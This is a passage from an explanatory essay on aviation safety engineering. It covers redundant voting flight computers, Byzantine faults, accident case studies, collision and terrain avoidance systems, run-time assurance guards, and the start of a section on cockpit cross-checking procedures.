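The nine lanes perform the same function but are built differently. Bartley calls them identical, while Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing engineer who published several papers on the design, calls them dissimilar. The three lanes in each channel use processors from AMD, Intel and Motorola. *Dependable Systems* (2010), a university lecture, adds that Boeing used a different compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions, for each lane. A flaw in one make of chip or one compiler should therefore affect only one lane in three, and the other two can outvote it. A mistake in the shared requirements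 could still affect all nine.

The 777 protects against that with a *direct mode*, in which the actuator control electronics ignore the primary computers and follow the pilot's controls. The pilot also has mechanical control of two spoiler panels on the wings and a mechanical backup control for the tailplane.

### Voting on three sensor readings

Computers that calculate perfectly will still fly the aircraft badly if their sensors are wrong. For example, small vanes on the sides of the nose measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls.

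Suppose three vanes read 2.1, 2.4 and 9.0 degrees. The average, 4.5, is far from every reading and probably wrong. The middle value is 2.4. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) argues for choosing the middle value when at most one sensor is faulty. Either the middle value comes from a healthy sensor, or it comes from the faulty one but lies between two healthy readings and is therefore close enough to use.

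Selecting the middle value limits the damage from a bad sensor but does not identify it. To do that, designers set a threshold for how far a sensor may differ from the middle value and a persistence time for how long it may do so. The third vane, at 6.6 degrees from the middle value, would exceed a threshold of 3 degrees. With a persistence time of three seconds, a computer that compares the vanes once a second would stop using that vane after three such comparisons in a row.

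With only two vanes left, the computer has no majority if they later disagree. The 777 follows this sequence with its three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. It uses the middle reading while all three work. If only two are left and they differ by more than a set amount, it discards both readings and continues without radio altitude.

The threshold and the persistence time are a compromise. Healthy vanes never agree exactly, because air flows differently around each side of the nose and no two instruments are alike. Suppose the difference between a healthy vane and the middle value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each second's difference is independent of the last. The false disconnections then work out as follows:

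| Threshold | If one comparison is enough | If three in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | about 160 an hour | once in 3 hours |
| 3 degrees | about 10 an hour | once in 14,000 hours |
| 4 degrees | once in 4 hours | once in a billion hours |

A threshold of 2 degrees catches a bent vane that reads 2.5 degrees too high, while thresholds of 3 and 4 degrees miss it. But the tighter threshold also disconnects far more healthy vanes. A longer persistence time greatly reduces false disconnections but leaves a real fault in place for longer. This delay poses little risk with three vanes, because the middle value protects the aircraft in the meantime, but with a runaway elevator even three seconds could be too long.

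Briere and colleagues say the thresholds must be "wide" enough to prevent unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate any undetected error. Airbus engineers therefore calculate how an error just below the threshold would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure.

The right-hand column of the table is also too optimistic. A gust lasts longer than a second, so three bad comparisons in a row are much more likely than the bell curve implies. Multiplying the probabilities is a mistake here because the errors aren't independent, as with two pedestrian detectors on a dark road.

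False disconnections can be dangerous. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 shut down around touchdown on a wet runway in Taipei. The aircraft lost its thrust reversers, automatic brakes and ground spoilers, and stopped about ten metres from the end of the runway. The official explanation, as Daniels summarises it in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, is that the command and monitoring units were not synchronised closely enough, so they read slightly different inputs and reached different results even though nothing had broken. All three computers made the same comparison in the same conditions, so the check became a common cause of failure.

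### Byzantine faults

Voting relies on every computer having the same information. With a *Byzantine fault*, they don't, because the faulty unit sends different values to different receivers. The name comes from a puzzle by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and two colleagues, in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors who send conflicting messages.

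Butler gives an example with numbers. The true value of a measurement is 177. Two healthy input units read it as 176 and 177, and a third, faulty unit sends 207 to one computer and 7 to another:

| | Values received | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 176, 177, 207 | 177 |
| Computer B | 7, 176, 177 | 176 |

Two healthy flight computers can choose different values that are both reasonable. If the system requires outputs to match exactly, it may flag a healthy computer as faulty. If it tolerates small differences, nothing happens at first. But each calculation uses results from the one before, so the difference can grow past the allowed limit, and the system may then disconnect a healthy computer.

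The solution is for the receivers to exchange the values they received before they calculate. Suppose one unit sends a value to three computers. Each computer forwards its copy to the other two, then takes the middle of the three values it holds. If the sender is faulty, the three computers still hold the same three values and reach the same answer, whatever the sender did. If one computer is faulty and the sender is working, the other two each hold at least two correct copies, so the middle value is correct. With only two receivers, there would be no way to tell whether the sender or the other receiver was at fault.

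In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes 3*f* + 1 separately protected units, so tolerating one fault takes four. Some of these units can be simpler than a full computer. The Draper Laboratory built a system with three processors and three relays, which only pass messages on and contain about 50 logic gates each.

An ordinary hardware defect can cause such a fault, though many engineers used to think these faults too strange to worry about because hardware has no intent to deceive. *Application Agreement and Integration Services* (Driscoll, Hall and Schweiker, 2013) describes a case from 13 May 2008, when a Space Shuttle was being prepared for launch. A cracked diode in a unit that passed data to the four main computers shortened some of the electrical pulses. Whether a computer could read a shortened pulse depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. The computer with the least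 sensitive receiver lost some of the data and disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later another dropped out, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed as well. All four computers were working correctly, and four were enough to tolerate the fault, but the shuttle's designers had not written the fault-handling logic to cope with it.

Thresholds can produce a similar split even without a fault. Suppose three sensors read 0.1, 3.0 and 5.9 degrees, and each computer rejects any reading more than 3 degrees from the middle one. If one computer samples the middle sensor a moment early, at 3.2, it rejects the lowest reading, which is 3.1 degrees away. Another computer that samples it a moment late, at 2.8, rejects the highest reading because that is now 3.1 degrees away. Driscoll and colleagues warn that computers can stay divided in this way and later follow different sensors.

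### False spikes on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three *air data inertial reference units*, which supply speed, attitude and angle of attack, began producing brief false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the flight computers responded two minutes later by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

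The A330 had three sources of angle of attack and a filter meant for this kind of error. When a reading jumped too far from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to current readings. If a unit stayed wrong for long enough, they stopped using it. A single spike ended within the 1.2 seconds, so the filter removed it. On this flight, a second spike arrived just as the hold ended. The computers accepted it, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

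The spikes were too short to trigger the permanent exclusion, and their timing let them get past the temporary hold. Both halves of each computer applied the same rule to the same data, so they agreed on the wrong command.

flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That rate would be within the FAA's limit for hazardous failures, one in 10 million hours, though a single event gives only a rough estimate. It also explains why testing had not exposed the weakness. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from one unit can no longer cause a pitch-down, as the ATSB confirmed.

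### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the original 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the whole horizontal tail, which has more effect than the elevators. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, so there was no vote between them.

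On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down, and after the pilots raised it, MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed. The following March, a false reading led to a similar crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Even the loosest threshold in the table above would have caught a 21-degree disagreement. A second reading could not have shown which vane was right, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the safe response to a disagreement is to switch it off. The redesigned version does this when the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

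Lala (2019), in a talk on dependable computing, asked whether a function that worked on its own and with full authority was safety-critical. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, which made a single sensor look acceptable for MCAS. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, but had not added a second sensor.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

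The simplest kind of redundancy failed on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket measured its attitude and motion with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was on standby.

The software came from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came close to this limit, and the programmers had left the conversion unprotected to save processing time. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number became too large, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The engine nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket broke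 up.

The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the routine served no purpose after lift-off. The specification told each unit to stop its processor when an error occurred. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably fine, but it is dangerous for a software error, because the other unit will fail in the same way. The board pointed out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

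### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while one ELAC was handing over to the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

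The airline identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it. Airbus then concluded that one version of the ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory. In the worst case, Airbus said, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

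On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The FAA issued its own emergency order the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were affected. Airlines could repair many of them by going back to the previous software version, L103+.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. In its published account, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports, it calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. The account does not explain how a wrong command got past the monitoring unit, or whether the handover moved the elevators. Until investigators settle these questions, the incident is weak evidence against comparing computers in pairs. It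 is stronger evidence about software updates, because the A320 had been in service for 37 years and that record was a poor guide to a weakness that appeared only with L104.

### Choices for the designer

When two units disagree, they cannot tell which of them is faulty, so the pair has to shut down and hand over to another pair. With three units, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one and keep running. Butler notes that pairs need four processors instead of three but much simpler software, because nobody has to write the logic that identifies the faulty unit.

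That logic is a common source of trouble. When NASA tested an experimental F-16 with redundant computers, most of the problems came from the software that managed the redundancy. A Malaysia Airlines 777 had a similar problem in August 2005. One of the accelerometers in its inertial unit had failed four years earlier, and the unit had stopped using it. When another accelerometer failed on a flight from Perth, a software error brought the first one back into use, and the aircraft pitched up sharply. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* reported that the designers had considered this kind of failure impossible and that the crew had no checklist for it.

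Butler considers the use of separately written versions of the same program discredited, citing the experiment by Knight and Leveson. This goes too far, because a second version still prevented most failures in that experiment. Butler's preference for channels that do the job in different ways is better supported. On the A320, for example, a mistake in the sophisticated control laws need not affect the simple direct laws. Briere and colleagues treat different software as an extra precaution and do not accept lower quality in any version because of it. Different hardware seems less urgent, because Butler knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, but of many lost to errors in application software.

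A flight computer that detects a fault can shut down or carry on. Shutting down is right when a healthy backup is ready to take over, or when the aircraft can manage without the function, as it can with MCAS. It is wrong when the same cause is about to shut down every other unit. Designers can reduce this danger by making the last unit harder to disconnect, or by adding a much simpler backup. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) describes such a backup on the Airbus A350. If all the main computers fail or lose electrical power, a separate system with its own generator controls the elevators, rudder and inboard ailerons using direct laws.

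Designers also have to decide what activates the backup. The Space Shuttle carried a fifth computer with different software, in case a bug disabled the four main ones. If that computer could take control on its own, a fault in it could disable a healthy primary system. If it needed the primary system to hand over control, that might never happen. Butler concludes that switching to the backup has to involve a person, which works only if the crew recognise the problem and act in time.

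## Adding an independent check on where the aircraft is heading

Voting detects a flight computer whose output differs from the others, but it can't detect a dangerous course when the computers are all working correctly. If a crew select an altitude below the peaks ahead, all nine lanes of a Boeing 777's flight computers will calculate the same correct elevator movement for the descent. To catch that mistake, the aircraft needs equipment that predicts its path and checks whether anything is in the way.

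### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the flight computers measure airspeed, angle of attack, bank and load, and limit what the pilot's stick can command. If an A320 pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to at most 67 degrees, roughly the angle at which a level turn loads the wings to their limit of 2.5 g. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft reaches its highest safe angle of attack without stalling. The protection compares the aircraft's present state with fixed limits and acts continuously as the aircraft nears them, so it needs to predict very little.

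In normal operation an Airbus pilot cannot exceed the limits. On the 777 the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can still exceed them. The Airbus approach protects a startled pilot better, while the Boeing approach lets the pilot override the computers if they are wrong. The computers were wrong on Qantas flight 72, where false angle-of-attack readings triggered the protection in level flight.

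The protection can also disappear when a crew most needs it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The loss of reliable speeds created the emergency and also made the computers switch to a simpler control law that has no stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

### Terrain warning

Envelope protection keeps an aircraft flyable, but the aircraft can still be flown into the ground, which the industry calls *controlled flight into terrain*. The first widely used defence, from the 1970s, used a radio altimeter to warn the crew when the ground was rising towards them too fast. Because the altimeter pointed straight down, it could not detect a cliff ahead. Later versions add GPS and a stored terrain map, and project the flight path forward. They typically give a caution about 60 seconds before a predicted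 impact and a "pull up" warning at about 30 seconds, but the pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre.

Airline crashes of this kind became much rarer as the equipment spread, although better navigation and ground radar also helped. The warnings still help only if crews believe them. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing 45 people. The warnings had begun 38 seconds before impact, but the captain assumed the terrain map was wrong and switched the system off. Indonesian investigators found in simulator tests that pulling up as late as 24 seconds after the first warning could have saved the aircraft.

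Fighter pilots got much less benefit from warnings. According to Air Force Magazine, the US Air Force put six different warning systems on the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning is useless to a pilot who has lost consciousness. The systems also often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off.

### Twenty-four seconds to a collision

The *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS) protects airliners from colliding with each other. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes how it works. About once a second, the unit sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose *transponders* reply automatically. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The unit uses successive replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing and how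 long it will be until their closest approach.

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. A *resolution advisory* gives them a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as a climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, though on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it.

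Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots. They cover a mile every six seconds, so they have 24 seconds left. The published thresholds depend on altitude:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Alert in force with 24 seconds left | Height one aircraft can gain after a resolution advisory | Separation TCAS aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
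| Below 1,000 ft | 20 s | none | none | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 s | 15 s | traffic | 210 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | traffic | 340 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | resolution | 460 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | resolution | 590 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | resolution | 710 ft | 600 ft |

TCAS is designed for a pilot who reacts after 5 seconds, accelerates gently at a quarter of a g and then holds 1,500 feet a minute. At cruising altitude, one aircraft flown this way needs about 31 seconds to gain 600 feet, so the 35-second threshold leaves about 4 seconds to spare. If the advisory came with only 24 seconds left, the aircraft would gain about 440 feet. In the lowest band that has resolution advisories, one aircraft cannot reach the target alone, so the crews have to rely on both aircraft moving or on already being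 at different heights. The designers accepted less protection there to avoid constant alerts near airports.

Dividing distance by closing speed gives a misleading answer when two aircraft converge slowly. If they are 1 mile apart and closing at 60 knots, they have 60 seconds by that calculation, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified time:

modified time = (*r* − *D*²/*r*) / closing speed

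Here *r* is the distance between the aircraft and *D* is a safety distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for resolution advisories at cruising altitude. In this example the result is negative, so the aircraft already count as too close. A separate test checks whether they are also close in altitude, or soon will be.

TCAS works independently of air traffic control and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment, so it lacks some of the information they have. When one aircraft is climbing to 30,000 feet and another is descending to 31,000, TCAS has no access to the altitudes set in the autopilots. It may therefore predict a collision from the vertical speeds, even though the aircraft will level off 1,000 feet apart. Most resolution advisories come within 2,000 feet of such a level-off. Over about nine million flight hours in core European airspace, EUROCONTROL counted one resolution advisory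 every 7,250 hours.

TCAS also cannot prevent every collision. In 2006 an Embraer jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil, which hid the jet from a Boeing 737's TCAS and put the jet's own TCAS on standby. The two collided, and all 154 people on the 737 died. TCAS also issues no resolution advisories near the ground. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* notes that this limit applied in the 2025 collision over Washington.

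### A table in place of rules

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of the hand-written alerting rules with a large table of numbers. Engineers begin with a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, with a very high one for a collision and lower ones for an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction. A computer then uses a method called *dynamic programming* to work out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the unit estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, with the uncertainty in each, and looks up the expected penalties every second.

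This lets ACAS X wait when the risk is low and alert earlier when it is high. European regulators approved the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in March 2025. A version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also command turns, and manufacturers may connect it so that the aircraft responds automatically.

Although a computer generated the table, ACAS Xa does not learn in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same output. Its weak point is the model of aircraft behaviour behind the table. If real aircraft behave in ways that the model treats as very unlikely, the table will undervalue an early alert.

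### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing courses. Both had working TCAS units. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

- **21:34:42** Both crews receive a traffic advisory.
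- **21:34:49** The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet.
- **21:34:56** The Tupolev starts down. In the same second, its TCAS commands a climb and the Boeing's commands a descent. The Boeing's captain obeys.
- **21:35:03** The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
- **21:35:10** The Boeing's TCAS commands a faster descent.
- **21:35:24** The Tupolev's TCAS commands a faster climb.
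- **21:35:32** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot objected again near the end, but the descent continued.

The collision resulted from the combination of the two instructions, and either one alone would probably have prevented it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so a Boeing that stayed level would have passed well above it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

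The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his radar display. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone. An audible alert sounded in Zurich, but nobody noticed it. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller missed the report.

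The BFU also blamed the rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a far worse accident in Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their TCAS command to descend. Violent last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

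In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, gave advisories this priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Under the present rule, pilots must follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. Once pilots report an advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take priority over TCAS advisories.

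TCAS should take priority over the controller because it coordinates its advice to the two aircraft. A controller may not know that an advisory exists, and a pilot who disobeys one also undermines the other crew's advisory. Engineers have since made the software better at handling a pilot who disobeys. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as both descended. Version 7.1 detects this pattern and can reverse the command to the crew who are obeying.

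Crews have not always followed the rule. In radar data from the late 2010s, EUROCONTROL found that crews were correctly following only 55% of initial resolution advisories after eight seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead of warning the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. It combines GPS and inertial navigation with a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off. The software continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the software commands the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

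A fixed minimum altitude would be simpler but would suit few situations. At 500 knots, an aircraft loses roughly another 730 feet after it begins a 5 g pull from a 30-degree dive, but only about 85 feet from a 10-degree dive. A limit high enough to protect a pilot in the steeper dive would keep interrupting pilots in shallower dives unnecessarily.

To decide when the system should act, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles. Air Force Magazine reports that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The developers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. An alert pilot would normally already have pulled up by then.

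The requirements for Auto GCAS come in an unusual order, which *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection, as the FAA's *GCAS introduction* explains. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the detailed requirements, which include deliberate gaps in protection. For example, Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem that it relies on has failed.

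Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, including a student who had lost consciousness in a high-speed turn. This is strong evidence, because in a typical save the aircraft was seconds from the ground and nobody was recovering it. The contrast with the six warning systems also suggests that taking control prevented the crashes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but that is a developer's estimate and not a measured rate.

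There is much less evidence on nuisance activations. Fighter Sweep, a blog by military pilots, quotes a member of a test squadron who recalled three in 1,000 flight hours, plus early complaints from pilots practising low-level gunnery. This recollection is weak evidence, but the developers clearly took the problem seriously. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 test programme, followed by changes to the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers to reduce unwanted activations. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that a nuisance-free algorithm was one of the main factors in test pilots' trust in the system.

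The pilot can still override Auto GCAS, but the system acts at the last moment, which leaves no time for conflicting control inputs. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on tests of an earlier version, as saying that an override of 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

### The last recoverable moment

TCAS gives its command up to 35 seconds ahead and Auto GCAS less than one second ahead, yet both follow the same rule. A guard should intervene at the last moment from which the fallback can still recover, and no earlier. An airliner's fallback is a pilot who needs five seconds to react and then manoeuvres gently, with passengers on board. An F-16's fallback is a computer pulling 5 g. The guard should act when:

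time left = time to detect the danger + time to respond + time the fallback needs + a margin for error

The guard should take control or command a manoeuvre only at the last point at which the fallback still works. If it acts earlier, it interrupts people who would have solved the problem themselves, and they learn to ignore it or switch it off. A quiet earlier notice, like a traffic advisory, does less harm.

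Railways have used the same calculation for decades. *Automatic train protection* works backwards from the point where the train must stop and calculates the highest safe speed at every point before it. The result is a *braking curve*. If the brakes take *t* seconds to bite and then slow the train at a rate *a*, a train at speed *v* needs this distance:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 4 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train at 160 kilometres an hour needs about 1,590 metres to stop. With 800 metres left, its speed must be no more than 111 kilometres an hour, and with 400 metres left, no more than 76. The European Train Control System warns a driver whose speed gets too close to the limit for the remaining distance, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

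Choosing the safety margin is the hard part. On slippery rails the same train might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared and need about 2,150 metres to stop. A braking curve drawn for that case is safe in all weathers, but on a dry day it forces drivers to brake more than 500 metres earlier than necessary. Designers of every guard face a similar trade-off because they have to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the fallback's performance.

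The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a general form of the rule. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified one, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises. Engineers first work out the *recoverable set*, which is every state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. On each cycle, the decision logic checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the system outside that set, allowing for the worst disturbance. If it could, the simple controller takes over, because one cycle later it might be unable to keep the system safe.

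The guarantee holds however badly the complex controller works, provided that the recoverable set is right and the measurements of where the system is within it are accurate. The complex controller could be a neural network, an old program or a person.

The standards body ASTM International turned this pattern, which it calls *run-time assurance*, into an aircraft standard, F3269. It first published the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits, and a switch hands control from the complex function to a recovery function when necessary. Auto GCAS fits this pattern, with a human pilot as the complex function.

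Sudden switching has drawbacks, since a last-moment recovery is violent and the main controller may keep returning to the limit. *Control barrier functions* offer an alternative. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, and require that:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

The closer the aircraft gets to the limit, the more slowly it is allowed to approach. Of the commands that meet this condition, a filter picks the one closest to the pilot's. A small value of the constant *k* brings gentle corrections early, which some pilots may regard as interference, while a large value comes close to switching at the last moment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on such filters aboard the VISTA F-16, a fighter modified to test experimental flight software.

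### Guards around learned components

Run-time assurance appeals to engineers who want to use machine learning in aircraft, because it moves most of the burden of proof to the monitor. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could work under existing practice. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. Engineers can build a simple monitor to level A and the complex function it checks to level C.

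Fenn and colleagues also point out that a network's output may lie within a normal range and still be unsafe in the situation at hand, while a monitor that takes the situation into account is more complex and harder to verify. They add that there is no widely accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails, and without that figure nobody can calculate how often the guard will have to act.

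Regulators have moved cautiously. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, and separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and deals largely with the quality of the data and the training process. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, were still working on a joint standard for developing machine-learning components in 2025.

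These efforts mostly try to make the learned component itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guards, place this approach and guarding at opposite ends of a spectrum and expect real systems to combine them. The case for guards is strong in aircraft because mountains are mapped and don't move, and most airliners broadcast their altitude. The successful guards described here also contain no machine learning.

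## Writing cockpit procedures in which two pilots check each other

Collision and terrain warnings usually come in the last minute before an accident. Many of the mistakes that lead to such accidents, such as a missing weight or one wrong digit in an altitude, happen much earlier and look harmless at the time. Airlines rely on the two pilots to find these mistakes in each other's work while they are still easy to correct.

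### Why skilled pilots need checking

Expert pilots make small errors on most flights. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 airline flights that Berman, an airline pilot, observed from the spare cockpit seat. He recorded at least one departure from written procedure on every flight, though many were trivial. An earlier study cited in the paper found at least one error on 64% of flights, but it probably counted fewer minor lapses.

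One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot can get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the pilots made errors in well under 1% of the opportunities for error, so they were not careless.

That is good for human work, but far from one in a billion. No regulator could certify a pilot to that figure, because even a career of 20,000 flight hours without an error is far too short to demonstrate it.

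Many errors are reversible for a while. A pilot who dials a wrong altitude can correct it in two seconds, but if nobody notices, the aircraft may be descending towards another aircraft a few minutes later. The procedures therefore give one pilot the job of looking for errors, so that they are caught early.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) makes one pilot, called the pilot monitoring, responsible for following the state of the aircraft, calling out deviations and intervening if necessary. The role does not depend on rank, so the captain is often the pilot monitoring. Only one pilot controls the flight path at a time, but under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) the other should be ready and able to take over. When they swap, one pilot hands over control aloud and the other accepts it aloud, so both know who is flying.

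### The checks in flight order

| Procedure | Error it targets | Separate information for the checker | If the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff calculation | Wrong weight, runway or starting point | Load sheet and airport chart, entered on a second tablet | Find the cause and recalculate |
| Checklist | Forgotten or wrongly set item | The switch, lever or indicator itself | Correct the item and check it again |
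| Readback | Misheard instruction | The controller's knowledge of the instruction | The controller corrects it and the pilot reads it back again |
| New altitude | Wrong number dialled | The clearance as the second pilot heard it | Redial, or ask the controller if the pilots remember different numbers |
| Callout | Unnoticed drift from the planned path | The second pilot's own instruments | The pilot flying corrects it, or the pilot monitoring takes over |
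| Approach gate | Trying to rescue a bad approach | Fixed limits on speed, path and configuration | Abandon the approach |

**Takeoff calculation.** Before departure, the pilots calculate the engine thrust and the takeoff speeds, including the *decision speed*, the highest speed at which they can safely abort. Airliners often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear, so entering the wrong weight or runway length can make the aircraft accelerate too slowly. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff* cites a survey at one airline in which half of the crews who replied had experienced errors in takeoff data or configuration.

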